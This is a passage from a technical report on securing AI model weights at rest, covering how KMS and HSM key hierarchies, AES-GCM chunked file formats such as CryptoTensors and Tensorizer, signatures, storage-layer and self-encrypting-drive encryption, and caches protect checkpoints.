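The coordinating process can also compute the shard keys from a checkpoint key. It unwraps the checkpoint key with one call, combines it with each shard's number in a key derivation function, and sends each process only the key for its own shard. Nobody can work backwards from a shard key to the checkpoint key, so a leak from an ordinary process exposes only 14 GB. A leak from the coordinating process still exposes the whole checkpoint.

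Small units do little against an attacker who can call the KMS, because the attacker can make 1,000 requests instead of one. A leaked KEK also exposes every DEK under it, whatever the unit size. One DEK per shard is still the better default for the example model, because the extra calls add little overhead and no ordinary training process needs a key to the whole checkpoint.

### Separating keys by model, environment and purpose

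A KEK should cover only data that the same people and machines need. If training, evaluation and serving all used one KEK, a stolen account from an evaluation server could unwrap the DEKs of every training checkpoint. For the example model, the developer could divide the KEKs like this:

| KEK | Data it covers | May wrap | May unwrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14 TB checkpoints | Training jobs | Jobs that resume training; the job that prepares weights for release |
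| Evaluation | 2 TB copies for testing | The release job | Evaluation servers |
| Serving, one per site | 2 TB files for users' requests | The release job | Replicas at that site |
| Backup | Copies kept for emergencies | The backup job | Nobody without special approval |

Each model has its own set of key-encryption keys (KEKs), so the developer can withdraw access to one model without interrupting the others. The environment where engineers test new software also has its own set, and the tests preferably use a small model of little value.

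This separation takes little extra work, because the release job writes new files for serving anyway and can encrypt them under new DEKs. To save storage, the developer could use the same ciphertext at several sites and wrap its DEKs separately under each site's KEK. Each additional site then needs only a few kilobytes of wrapped keys, but a DEK that leaks at one site decrypts the same piece of the file at all of them.

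Each key should also have only one function. Suppose key A may both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data, and key B may leave the HSM only in wrapped form. An intruder can ask the HSM to wrap B under A, then to decrypt the result with A as if it were ordinary data. The HSM allows both commands and returns B in plaintext.

This matters in envelope encryption because the HSM has to unwrap DEKs with a KEK and return them in plaintext to machines outside it. A KEK must therefore never be allowed to wrap another KEK. The root key does wrap KEKs, so that the developer can store them on ordinary disks and load them into any HSM with the same root key, but it should only be able to unwrap them into the HSM's internal memory.

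### The ceremony that creates the root key

No other key protects the root key, so its security depends on how people create it and who can restore it later. Organisations create root keys in a ceremony, a scripted procedure carried out in front of witnesses. The developer writes down every command in advance and appoints an operator, several custodians from different teams, and a witness who reports to none of them.

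The group meets in a room with no network connection. It checks the HSM's serial number and seals against the delivery papers, and the firmware version against the certificate. The operator resets the device, which removes any keys already on it, and selects the certified mode. The operator then uses the HSM to generate the root key, which is permitted only to wrap and unwrap KEKs.

The HSM splits the secret needed to restore the root key into shares and writes one share to each custodian's smartcard. For example, any three of five cards can restore the key, but two reveal nothing about it. Entrust's nShield uses separate commands to write a share and to change its PIN. Before anyone leaves, the group restores the root key on a second HSM and uses it to unwrap a test key that the first HSM wrapped. Otherwise, they might discover a faulty card only after the original HSM has failed.

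The custodians seal their cards in numbered bags and store them in different places. Everyone signs a log of the commands, serial numbers and any departures from the script. An auditor will depend on this log, because examining the HSM years later can't rule out that someone copied the key during its creation. For the same reason, the HSM should generate the root key itself. If someone generates it on a laptop and imports it, the laptop may keep a copy, and the HSM can't detect this.

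### Dedicated HSMs, cloud HSMs and shared KMSs

A developer can buy HSMs, rent them from a cloud provider, or use a KMS whose HSMs serve many customers.

| | Dedicated HSM | Cloud HSM | Multi-tenant KMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owned by the developer | Owned by the provider, reserved for one customer | Owned by the provider, shared by many customers |
| Control of keys | Developer's own administrators and smartcards | Developer's administrators, over a network | Policies that the developer writes and the provider's software enforces |
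| Developer's work | Buildings, spare devices, firmware, ceremonies | User accounts and backups | Mainly policies |
| Main weakness | The developer's own mistakes | The provider has physical access | The developer has to trust the provider's software and staff |

According to ExecutiveBiz, Thales builds the same certified module into an expansion card, a network appliance and a hosted service. A buyer therefore can't use the certificate to choose among them, but they differ in who has physical access to the module.

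As worded, RAND's third security level rules out a multi-tenant KMS, because other organisations share its machines. A cloud HSM might be acceptable if the provider reserves the whole device for the developer. Some providers let a customer connect the KMS to an HSM that serves only that customer, which combines the KMS's convenient policies with unshared hardware.

But dedicated hardware leaves more work to the developer. An HSM typically checks a caller's password, certificate or smartcard, but not whether the caller is an approved evaluation job on an approved server. In a multi-tenant KMS, the provider's software makes such checks. With a dedicated HSM, the developer has to run similar software in front of the HSM and protect it just as carefully, because the HSM will carry out any request the software passes on.

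In the cloud, security also depends on who can change its policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even if a provider's staff can't log into customers' machines, the provider can still reconfigure services, including their security policies, through administration interfaces. They add that outsiders may struggle to verify restrictions on the provider's staff, although a third party has checked those in Amazon's Nitro system.

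### Two errors that defeat the HSM

A developer can buy a good HSM and still leave keys on the machine that holds the data. For example, software may save unwrapped DEKs to the local disk to restart faster, or a programmer debugging a failed load may write a DEK to a log file. To check for this, an auditor can copy the machine's disk, start the copy on a computer with no network connection, and try to decrypt a shard. If this works, the disk contains a usable key.

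The auditor should then repeat the test on a computer that can reach the KMS. If the shard now decrypts, the disk contains no key but does contain a credential that works from any machine. An intruder with this credential can send the HSM the 40 kB of wrapped DEKs for a checkpoint and receive 32 kB of plaintext DEKs, without breaking into the HSM or extracting the KEK. Revoking the credential prevents further requests, but the intruder can still use the DEKs they already have on any copy of that ciphertext.

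A developer can make this theft harder by tying the credential to one machine, for example with a private key that can't leave that machine's TPM. Protected key release makes it harder still. The credential's permissions should also be narrow. A job that only saves checkpoints needs permission to wrap DEKs but not to unwrap them, so a credential stolen from it couldn't be used to decrypt earlier checkpoints. The KMS can also limit the number of unwrap requests from each account and raise an alarm if 1,000 arrive when no job is scheduled to load a checkpoint.

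## Encrypting checkpoint files so that they stay secret, intact and quick to load

Checkpoints can leak even when an HSM keeps the KEK secure, because ordinary software on the training machines encrypts them. That software usually uses AES-GCM, which is fast and secure, but a single programming mistake can make the encryption insecure.

### How AES-GCM encrypts and authenticates

By itself, AES turns one 16-byte block into another. AES-GCM uses it to generate a keystream, a long run of random-looking bytes. For each message, the software chooses a nonce, a 12-byte value that can be public but must never repeat under the same key. It appends a 4-byte counter to the nonce, encrypts the result with AES, and raises the counter by one for each further block. With key K, nonce N and plaintext blocks P₁, P₂ and so on, the ciphertext blocks are

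Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, N ‖ i + 1)

Here ‖ joins two values, and ⊕ (XOR) flips every plaintext bit where the keystream has a 1. XORing the ciphertext with the same keystream restores the plaintext. No block depends on another, so a processor can encrypt or decrypt many at once.

GCM reserves the counter value 1 for the tag. The software encrypts a block of zeros to get H, the authentication subkey, and evaluates a polynomial at H:

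T = X₁Hᵐ + X₂Hᵐ⁻¹ + … + XₘH + AES(K, N ‖ 1)

The blocks X₁ to Xₘ contain the associated data, the ciphertext and the lengths of both. Associated data is information that GCM authenticates without encrypting, such as a version number. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field where addition is XOR.

If the software encrypts two shards with the same key and nonce, the keystreams are identical. XORing the ciphertexts cancels them out, so C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, and an attacker who has both ciphertexts learns which bits differ between the two shards. If the attacker knows one of the plaintexts, perhaps because the developer has since published that version of the model, they can compute the other without the key. XORing the two tags also cancels their last term, which leaves an equation with H as the only unknown. The attacker can solve it to get a short list of candidates for H and then forge tags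 for altered files.

Nonces can repeat after a crash. A training program might number its nonces and save the current number in each checkpoint. If it crashes while writing a checkpoint and restarts from the previous one, the number goes back to its earlier value, and the program encrypts new weights with nonces it has already used. This would eventually happen in a run that fails every few hours, as Meta's did. Using a new DEK for each shard of each checkpoint prevents it, provided the program also generates a new DEK when it retries a failed save.

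### The limits on one message and one key

The 4-byte counter limits a message to 2³² − 2 blocks, or about 64 GiB, which is enough for a 14 GB shard but not for a consolidated 2 TB file.

The other limit applies to random nonces. After n messages, the chance that two of them share a nonce is roughly n² / 2⁹⁷. The rules allow up to 2³² messages per key, which limits the chance to about one in 8.6 billion.

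NIST (2007) set these rules in the standard SP 800-38D, which it is now revising. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops considered the limit of 2³² messages a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which closed on 31 July, proposed an additional mode called wGCM, which would use 24-byte nonces and a version of AES with 32-byte blocks, and might allow 2⁶⁴ messages per key. The revision still had no draft text then, so the 2007 rules remained in force. The only firm change is that NIST will drop tags shorter than 12 bytes. A format with 12-byte nonces and 16-byte tags should therefore still be allowed after the revision.

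### Splitting a shard into chunks

If a developer encrypts a 14 GB shard as one message with one tag, a reader must process all 14 GB before trusting any of it. In *AES-GCM-SIV*, Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019) warn that large messages encrypted with a related mode may not fit in memory, which tempts programmers to release plaintext before checking the tag. File formats avoid this by splitting the data into chunks, each with its own nonce and tag.

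With 4 MiB chunks, the example shard needs 14,000,000,000 / 4,194,304 ≈ 3,338 chunks. Each chunk adds a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, for a total of 93 kB per shard, or less than one part in 100,000. Other chunk sizes compare as follows.

| Chunk size | Chunks per shard | Nonces and tags | Share of the shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 KiB | 427,247 | 12 MB | 0.09% |
| 1 MiB | 13,352 | 374 kB | 0.003% |
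| 4 MiB | 3,338 | 93 kB | 0.0007% |
| 64 MiB | 209 | 6 kB | 0.00004% |

Each chunk counts as a message, so chunking uses up the message limit faster. A DEK that covers one shard uses less than a millionth of the limit. A single DEK for the whole model would reach the limit after 1,286 checkpoints, or 54 days of hourly saves.

Google's *Chcę szyfrować duże pliki lub strumienie danych*, the Polish edition of a guide to its Tink encryption library, recommends chunked AES-GCM for most files. But the recommended variant uses a 128-bit key, and RAND's second security level requires 256 bits, so a developer who has to meet that level can't use the default.

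### Binding each chunk to its place

A valid tag proves only that someone with the key encrypted the chunk at some time. An attacker who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key could swap two chunks, delete the last hundred, or insert chunks from an older checkpoint encrypted under the same DEK, and each chunk would still pass its check.

The remedy is to put the chunk's identity into the associated data:

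A = model ‖ checkpoint ‖ shard ‖ chunk number ‖ number of chunks

Each field needs a fixed length, because otherwise "12" followed by "3" looks the same as "1" followed by "23". When the reader checks chunk 7, it computes the tag with the number 7, so a chunk moved there from position 8 fails the check. The total number of chunks reveals whether any are missing from the end of the file. *Vault Cryptography*, the documentation for the cloud storage encryption program Cryptomator, describes a working format of this kind. For each 32 KiB chunk, it uses the chunk number and the nonce from the file's header as associated data. These values detect chunks that have been reordered or swapped between files, but not chunks missing from the end.

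Replacing an entire checkpoint is harder to detect. An attacker can restore last month's files with their wrapped DEKs and labels, and everything will match. The old checkpoint might date from before the model's safety training. To detect the replacement, the reader must take the model and checkpoint numbers from the job's instructions, not from the label beside the file, and the attacker must not be able to change those instructions.

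### Choosing a cipher mode

AES-GCM is the default, but three other modes come up often.

| Mode | Detects changes | If a nonce repeats | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Yes | Leaks differences between plaintexts and allows forgery | Files and network traffic |
| AES-GCM-SIV | Yes | Reveals only whether the plaintexts are equal | Several writers sharing one key |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Yes | Much the same damage as with AES-GCM | Processors without AES instructions |
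| AES-XTS | No | Has no nonce | Disk drives |

AES-GCM-SIV computes the tag from the plaintext first, then uses the tag as the starting value for the keystream. Two different plaintexts therefore get different keystreams even under the same nonce. Encryption requires a second pass over the data, however. Gueron and colleagues report that it runs at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM, while decryption is within 5 percent of AES-GCM's speed for messages of several kilobytes or more. With random nonces, their limits allow 2⁴⁸ messages of up to 32 MiB, which is ample for 4 MiB chunks. AES-GCM-SIV is the best choice if many training processes must share one DEK, but AES-GCM is the better choice for developers who need FIPS validation. NIST plans a different design, which it calls an accordion mode, for applications where nonces might repeat.

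AES-XTS encrypts each 16-byte block separately, in a way that depends on the block's position on the drive. It adds no authentication tag, so it can't detect tampering. If an attacker changes one bit of the ciphertext, the whole block decrypts to garbage, which replaces eight 16-bit parameters with random values. An attacker can also restore old blocks to their old positions. Encrypted drives use XTS because it leaves the length of the data unchanged, but it is a poor choice as a checkpoint's only encryption.

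### Reading one tensor without decrypting the file

Software stores weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as matrices. A machine rarely needs every tensor. Each GPU in a serving replica loads only its own part of the model, and a researcher may want only one layer.

Safetensors, a widely used format from Hugging Face, makes it easy to load a single tensor. A file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of the header. The header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions, and the raw numbers follow. To load one tensor, a program reads the header, jumps to the start position and reads to the end position. Encrypting the whole file as one message prevents the program from loading a tensor this way.

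Encrypting a file in chunks largely preserves the ability to load one tensor without reading the whole file. If a 300 MB tensor starts 5 GB into the data of the example shard, it lies in chunks 1,192 to 1,263, counting from zero. All full chunks have the same length, so the program can calculate where those 72 begin, then read and decrypt 302 MB instead of 14 GB. Alternatively, a format can encrypt each tensor separately.

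### CryptoTensors

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, took the second approach. Their format extends Safetensors and gives every tensor its own random DEK and nonce. A master key, which plays the part of a KEK, wraps the DEKs. The header stays readable and gains four fields:

- the location of the master key and the signing key
- each tensor's nonce, tag and wrapped DEK
- an access policy, with one part for the loading program and one for a key server
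- a digital signature over the header

The tags sit in the header, so the encrypted tensors have the same lengths and positions as the originals. An ordinary Safetensors program can open the file, but it reads ciphertext instead of weights.

The loading program retrieves keys automatically. It fetches the signing key from the location given in the header, checks the signature, and evaluates the local policy, which may require a particular device or an attestation. If the master key is on a remote key server, the program sends the server the header and its measurements of the machine. The server checks the signature and the remote policy before returning the master key. The program then decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the plaintext in memory.

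This procedure has three weaknesses. A user who controls the machine can alter the loader to skip the local policy, so only the remote policy offers real protection. The server sends out the master key (the KEK) itself, whereas an HSM would keep it and unwrap the DEKs. One compromised machine could therefore decrypt every file under that key, so each model needs its own master key. A loader that accepts any signing key the header points to would also accept an attacker's, so it needs its own list of acceptable signers.

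Zhu and colleagues tested 256-bit AES-GCM on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the models in Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running language models. The table gives results for three of the models, with the plain Safetensors figure first and the encrypted one second.

| Program and model | Load time (s) | First-token latency (s) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
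| Transformers, 0.6B | 1.2 / 2.7 | 0.050 / 0.053 | 23.2 / 22.0 |
| Transformers, 8B | 4.6 / 25.6 | 0.049 / 0.049 | 22.0 / 22.3 |
| Transformers, 32B | 21.2 / 107.7 | 0.136 / 0.129 | 10.3 / 10.4 |
| vLLM, 0.6B | 0.3 / 2.1 | 90.5 / 91.1 | 197 / 194 |
| vLLM, 8B | 1.7 / 27.1 | 122.0 / 123.1 | 116 / 113 |
| vLLM, 32B | 7.6 / 111.9 | 218.4 / 218.6 | 43.1 / 42.9 |

Encryption makes almost no difference once a model is loaded, because the weights are in plaintext by then. The vLLM latencies of more than a minute must include start-up work as well as generating the first token, so only the comparison within each pair is useful.

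The paper reports that encryption makes loading in vLLM about eight times slower on average, but its own measurements for the six models give slowdowns of between 6 and 20 times, with an average of 13. Copying and converting the data cause more of the delay than decryption does. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which copying the encrypted data took 0.185, converting the result into a Python object took 0.168, and decryption took 0.055. Saving a file took about 60 percent longer than without encryption, mostly because of copying.

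The test conditions also exaggerate the slowdown. The files were stored on a hard disk, yet vLLM loaded the unencrypted 32-billion-parameter model, about 65 GB, in 7.6 seconds. No hard disk is that fast, so the files were presumably already cached in the server's memory. Encryption would add a smaller percentage to the load time on a system that has to wait for slower storage.

For the example model, loading 2 TB at the measured vLLM rate would take nearly an hour in a single process. Decryption alone ran at about 5.6 GB per second, so decrypting the model would take six minutes, or 11 seconds if 32 processes shared the work. LMCache (2026), a project that stores language models' intermediate results for reuse, similarly estimates 4 to 8 GB per second per processor core, though for 128-bit keys. Decryption should therefore add little loading time in a well-written loader, and better code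 can remove the prototype's copying.

The CryptoTensors library has changed since the paper. Its version 0.2.3 code also offers ChaCha20-Poly1305, and a newer version of the file format splits tensors into 2 MiB chunks. The library adds each chunk's number to the tensor's nonce, so a chunk in the wrong position fails its check even though the library uses no associated data. KoalaVault's commercial tool, *Koava*, converts Safetensors files to the CryptoTensors format and uploads them to the company's platform.

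Zhu and colleagues also let users encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a random 10 percent of them made saving take about 5 percent longer. They suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, which may suit a company that has adapted a public model, but in a model trained from scratch every tensor is proprietary. The experiment measured only time and memory, not how much of the model a thief could rebuild from the unencrypted 90 percent.

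### CoreWeave's Tensorizer

The cloud company CoreWeave publishes Tensorizer, an older format that supports encryption and is designed to load models quickly over a network. vLLM can read Tensorizer files, including encrypted ones, according to its documentation, *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*. Tensorizer's own documentation, *Tensor Encryption*, says that it splits weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts them with XSalsa20-Poly1305, a relative of ChaCha20-Poly1305. Tensorizer decrypts the chunks in place, without the copies that slow down the CryptoTensors prototype, and can do so during the download. CoreWeave measured a decryption speed of 31 GiB per second on about 26 cores. At that speed, decrypting the 2 TB of example weights would take a minute.

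According to the same document, Tensorizer doesn't authenticate names, shapes or other metadata, and it doesn't protect against reordered or missing chunks. A storage administrator who can't read the weights could therefore still rearrange them. Tensorizer can also derive the key from a password, which the document advises against where a random key is possible. Its cipher, XSalsa20, isn't NIST-approved, so US federal agencies can't rely on the format for encryption.

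### What a readable header reveals

Both formats leave tensor names and shapes in plaintext. One tensor in the CryptoTensors tests has the shape 151,936 × 1,024. Anyone who sees this next to a name such as "embedding" learns that the model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and represents each by 1,024 numbers. The full list of names and shapes gives the number of layers, the width of each and the exact parameter count, which is most of the architecture that a thief would need.

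A new loader could decrypt a checkpoint's header first, as a separate chunk, and then jump to the right tensor. Zhu and colleagues argue that the header must stay readable for programs to find single tensors, but this is true only of existing tools. For an unreleased model, hiding the architecture is worth losing compatibility with those tools.

File sizes reveal less than the header does, but encrypting the header doesn't hide them. A set of serving files totalling 2 TB suggests a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. The developer can obscure the parameter count by padding files with random data before encryption. Padding 2 TB to 3 TB makes the estimate much less certain but takes 50% more storage. Observers of the storage system can still see how often the developer saves a checkpoint.

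### What signatures add

The same key encrypts and decrypts a chunk, so any serving replica that holds a DEK could produce altered weights with valid tags. An intruder on one replica could then plant those weights in shared storage for the others to load. A digital signature prevents this because the replicas have only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The private key can stay in an HSM that accepts requests only from the job that prepares releases.

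Google (2025) argues for signing models at every stage from training to use, because nobody can spot tampering by looking at the weights. The format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, uses one signature for a whole model. The signature covers a list of all the files, including configuration files and datasets, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each. For the 1,000 shards of the example checkpoint, 32-byte hashes would total 32 kB. The accompanying software, *Model Signing*, works with HSMs through PKCS #11, a standard interface. It also supports Sigstore, a service that makes signatures publicly visible. This is useful for published models but would reveal that internal ones exist.

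Signing hashes of the data is stronger than signing GCM tags, because someone who knows the DEK can compute the hash key H, change the data at will, and adjust one 16-byte block so that the tag stays the same. The signed header of CryptoTensors, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, contains tags but no hashes of the data. It therefore protects the weights against tampering by outsiders but not by a licensed user who has the key.

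The developer also has to choose whether to hash the ciphertext or the plaintext. Ciphertext hashes let a storage system check files without a key, but they change whenever the release job encrypts the weights again for another site. Plaintext hashes stay valid at every site, but an outsider could use them to test a guess, such as whether a file is identical to one from a public model, so the developer should encrypt the list of hashes.

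The verifier needs the expected signer's identity. IBM's *Signature verification* tells Granite users to include the company's signing identity in the command, so a valid signature from anyone else fails. An old release's signature also stays valid, so the signed list needs a version number that the loader can check against the requested version.

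## Choosing the storage layer and handling caches

CryptoTensors and Tensorizer encrypt weights in the application (the software that trains, releases or loads the model) before they reach storage. This takes more work to set up than turning on encryption in the drive, the operating system's block layer (which treats a disk as a sequence of small sectors), the file system, or an object store's server.

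A file written to disk passes through the application, the file system, the block layer and the drive, in that order. Every layer before the one that encrypts the file handles plaintext, and the later layers handle only ciphertext. An object store adds a second machine with its own file system and drives. If that machine encrypts the weights, they are readable there as well as on the developer's machine.

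### Five places to encrypt

| Where | Who holds the key | Who sees plaintext | Attacker it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | The drive, which a password from the machine unlocks | All software on the machine that may read the disk | Thief of a switched-off drive |
| Block device | The machine's operating system | The same software | The same thief, and the operator of a network disk |
| File system | The operating system, often with a key per directory | Programs that may read the directory while it is unlocked | The same two, and an intruder who finds the directory locked |
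| Object store's server | The provider, or a KMS that follows the developer's policy | The storage service and everyone it serves | Thief of the provider's drives; with a KMS key, also accounts without key rights |
| Application | A KMS, and the processes that unwrap DEKs | Those processes and whoever controls their machines | Storage administrators and the storage provider |

The network disk in the second row is a volume that a cloud provider stores on its own servers and attaches to a rented machine. The storage servers receive only ciphertext if the rented machine encrypts the sectors, but they receive plaintext if the provider handles the encryption. Both products may be labeled "encrypted disk".

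Server-side encryption with a KMS key is stronger than the object store's default because a reader needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the object. A storage administrator who grants themselves access only to the object can't get the weights. The provider's server still handles the plaintext during every upload and download.

The cost and convenience of the five options also differ.

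| Where | Cost in speed | Compression and deduplication | Smallest partial read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Practically none | Both work | A sector of 512 or 4,096 bytes |
| Block device | Small on slow drives, noticeable on fast ones | Work in the file system, fail in a disk array below it | A sector |
| File system | Similar processor work to the block device | Work if the file system does them before encrypting | A block of the file |
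| Object store's server | None for the developer, apart from KMS calls | The provider can do both before encrypting | Any range of bytes |
| Application | One processor core per 4 to 8 GB/s | The application has to compress first; deduplication mostly fails | A chunk, if the format has chunks |

The first two speed entries are based on *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (Brož, Čierniková and colleagues, 2026). A drive's encryption chip works as fast as the storage itself. Software encryption can keep up with a drive on the older SATA connection, which delivers about 500 MB per second in practice, but it becomes a significant bottleneck on the newest NVMe drives, which reach up to 12 GB per second. The paper gives no figure for the slowdown.

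Compression has to come before encryption, because ciphertext looks random and random data doesn't compress. Lossless compression can typically shrink weights in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, by around 30 percent, because their exponents cluster around a few values. That would reduce the example model from 2 TB to about 1.4 TB.

Deduplication, which stores identical data only once, saves little space on successive checkpoints because almost every value changes between them. It works better for exact copies, such as the serving files at several sites. If each site encrypts the same file with its own random DEK, the ciphertexts differ and the storage system keeps them all. Sharing one ciphertext between the sites avoids this.

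The application should encrypt the example model's shards, since this is the only option that keeps the weights from the storage provider in every case. But application encryption covers only the files that the application is written to encrypt. Temporary files, logs, swapped memory and crash dumps end up on the same disks, and encrypting the drive or block device covers those too.

### Known failures of self-encrypting drives

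A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything with a key it generates itself, even if nobody has set a password. Setting a password is supposed to lock that key so that the drive cannot recover it without the password.

In the 2019 paper *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel examined the firmware of nine drive models from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60 percent of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They rated five models as compromised, one as probably compromised, two as safe only in some configurations, and one as probably safe.

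In several drive models, the encryption key did not depend on the password. The firmware compared the password with a stored value, then used a key already stored on the drive. On the Samsung T3, a portable drive, Meijer and van Gastel connected a debugging device to the circuit board and changed the comparison so that it accepted any password. The drive then unlocked and decrypted its contents with AES as it normally would.

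The SanDisk X600 derived its key from the password, but in most configurations it also stored a copy of that key encrypted under a key of all zeros. When a user set a password on the Samsung 840 EVO, there was about a 1 in 20 chance that the earlier, unprotected key stayed on the drive until new data overwrote it, usually within a week. This happened because solid-state drives spread writes across memory cells to limit wear, so saving a new version of some data may leave the old version behind.

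The flaws also affected people who thought they were using software encryption, because BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, switched off its own encryption by default if a drive advertised built-in encryption. Microsoft changed this default after the disclosure. Seagate did not accept that its drives had a problem. It told CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its drives for the enterprise and Opal standards had "certified mitigations". Opal is the common industry standard for self-encrypting drives.

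Brož and colleagues tested 38 Opal drives without looking at their firmware. Because an Opal drive never outputs its ciphertext, they filled part of a drive with a simple pattern, had the drive generate a new key, and read the area again. This made the drive decrypt the old ciphertext with the new key. The result should look random, and any repetition in it reveals a mistake in the original encryption. Many newer drives return only zeros after a key change, so the test can't assess them.

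Five drives produced repeating patterns. Two of them used the same position value for every sector, so identical sectors gave identical ciphertext wherever they were on the drive. Brož and colleagues consider these flaws very hard to exploit. These flaws would reveal especially little about model weights, which rarely contain identical sectors apart from padding.

Worse, seven drives failed a test of their random number generators. Two of them just repeated the numbers 0 to 32. The manufacturers don't disclose whether the same generator produces the encryption key. If it does, a thief might be able to guess the key.

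After a change of sector size, one Micron drive could end up encrypting only part of the intended area, a flaw Micron fixed in new firmware. Manufacturers had already ended support for several others. The team also had to discard 12 drives because they offered only a password lock without encryption, and it repeatedly found such drives on sale as hardware-encrypted.

The team tested laptop and desktop drives, some of them second-hand, so the results don't show how often data-centre drives fail, but they do show that a buyer can't judge a drive by its feature list. A developer can run the team's open-source test suite on each drive model before buying in bulk, but the suite would not detect the unlinked passwords that Meijer and van Gastel found, because those drives respond to every command correctly.

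### What Caliptra LOCK changes

Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip designers can build into processors and controllers. LOCK (Open Compute Project [OCP], 2025) extends it to self-encrypting drives. The specification assumes an attacker as capable as a state, who may steal a drive, cut it open, and run altered firmware on it, possibly signed with the manufacturer's stolen key.

In an ordinary drive, the main firmware handles the encryption keys, so a bug anywhere in it can expose them. In a LOCK drive, only the Caliptra block can read these keys and load them into the encryption engine. The main firmware can ask for a key to be loaded but never sees it. An altered password check like the one on the T3 would gain the attacker nothing, because the block computes a secret from several inputs and the right key only comes out if all of them are correct:

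media key secret = KDF(epoch key, data protection key, multi-party keys)

KDF is a key derivation function. The data protection key comes from the drive's user, for example through a password. Each optional multi-party key belongs to another party that must agree before the data becomes readable. It can be unlocked only with an access key that the drive never stores permanently. The epoch key belongs to the drive and is used to erase the drive.

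The multi-party keys could help a developer who rents servers. The drive publishes a public key with a certificate. The developer's key service checks the certificate, encrypts the developer's access key with the public key and sends the result through the rented server, which can't read it. Someone who steals the drive and all the cloud provider's credentials would still lack the developer's access key.

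LOCK also makes erasure more trustworthy. According to OCP, cloud providers destroy old drives by default because they don't trust the drives' own erase functions. LOCK derives the epoch key from two parts, one stored in rewritable flash memory and the other derived from a seed stored in fuses, which are one-time switches on the chip. Blowing every fuse that holds the seed makes all data on the drive unreadable, and recovering a seed from blown fuses is extremely difficult. A drive has between 4 and 16 seeds, so its owner can erase it this way several times.

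Once the server using the drive has supplied the right inputs, LOCK does not stop it, or an intruder on it, from reading the weights in plaintext. The main firmware must still apply each key to the right area of the drive, so bugs like Micron's remain possible. OCP expects an outside review of every product with LOCK and lists storage products for Google and Microsoft as committed users. Until independent teams have tested finished drives, a developer should still encrypt the shards and treat LOCK only as a reason to prefer one drive over another.

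### Two independent layers

The NSA allows US government users to protect classified data with commercial products if they encrypt it twice. Its Data-at-Rest package, updated in March 2026, describes an inner layer that encrypts the data and an outer layer, from an independent product, that encrypts the result. Either layer should be sufficient by itself, but if one has a flaw like those in the drives above, the other still protects the data.

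The benefit depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is 1 in 10,000. But if both use the same encryption library, and that library has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that breaks both layers, the shared library is ten times as likely to expose the data as two separate flaws.

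For the example model, the inner layer could be AES-GCM in the application, with DEKs from the KMS. The outer layer could be a self-encrypting drive or LUKS, the standard block encryption on Linux. An auditor should look for anything the two have in common:

- the encryption library or chip
- the random number generator that makes the keys
- the password or credential that unlocks them
- the administrator who can reset them

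The most likely weak point is the credential used to fetch the keys. If a server fetches both keys from the same KMS with the same account, an intruder with that account can decrypt both layers. The server can avoid this by keeping the outer key in its own TPM.

Brož and colleagues also recommend combining a self-encrypting drive with software encryption where security requirements are high. The drive's encryption takes no processor time, so adding it to software encryption creates little overhead. Outside classified networks, the combination is most useful for drives that leave the developer's control, such as those at customer sites or in rented servers. It does not protect against someone who controls a running machine, because both layers are already unlocked.

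### Following a weight file through the caches

A weight file usually passes through several caches between the object store and the GPU, because fetching terabytes from distant storage for every start would be slow. A regional cache keeps popular files near the servers. Each server, or node, may keep a copy on its own drive. The operating system keeps recently read files in a page cache in spare memory, and the loading program also has its own memory.

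Whether these copies are readable depends on where the encryption takes place.

| Place | With application encryption | With only server-side and disk encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Object store | Ciphertext | Ciphertext on the drives, plaintext in the server's memory |
| Regional cache | Ciphertext | Plaintext to the cache's operator |
| Node-local drive | Ciphertext | Ciphertext if someone removes the drive, plaintext to software on the node |
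| Page cache | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| Memory of the loading program | Plaintext after decryption | Plaintext |

Full-disk encryption still leaves plaintext weights in the operating system's page cache, because the drive or block layer decrypts data before it reaches the cache. The plaintext stays there after the loading program exits, until the operating system reuses the memory. If the application decrypts the weights itself, the page cache holds only ciphertext and the plaintext stays in the program's own memory.

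Decrypting a model once and caching the plaintext on the local drive makes later starts only slightly faster. Reading 1 TB from a drive at 12 GB per second takes 83 seconds, and three cores that each decrypt 5 GB per second can keep up with the drive. A plaintext cache would therefore free up three cores for 83 seconds but save almost no waiting time. A server with several drives needs proportionally more cores, but GPU servers often have a hundred or more.

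The added risk is much larger. Plaintext caches of 1 TB on each of 400 nodes would amount to 200 complete copies of the example model on disk. Deleting the caches doesn't reliably erase the data, because a solid-state drive may keep old data in cells it hasn't reused yet, as the 840 EVO did with its keys. Cutting off a node's access to the KMS wouldn't help, since the node doesn't need a key to read plaintext. Caching in plaintext would also break the EU Code's rule on non-persistent memory.

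A plaintext cache in main memory is easier to justify. If an inference program crashes, its replacement can reload the weights from memory without reading the drive. The weights already pass through that memory during loading, so the cache only exposes them there for longer. If swapping is turned off, the cache disappears when the machine loses power.

Operators of ciphertext caches also don't need to be trusted with the weights. A cloud provider can run the regional cache, and nodes can fetch chunks from one another instead of from a single server. If a faulty or malicious node passes on altered data, the recipient can detect the change using the tags and the signed list of hashes.

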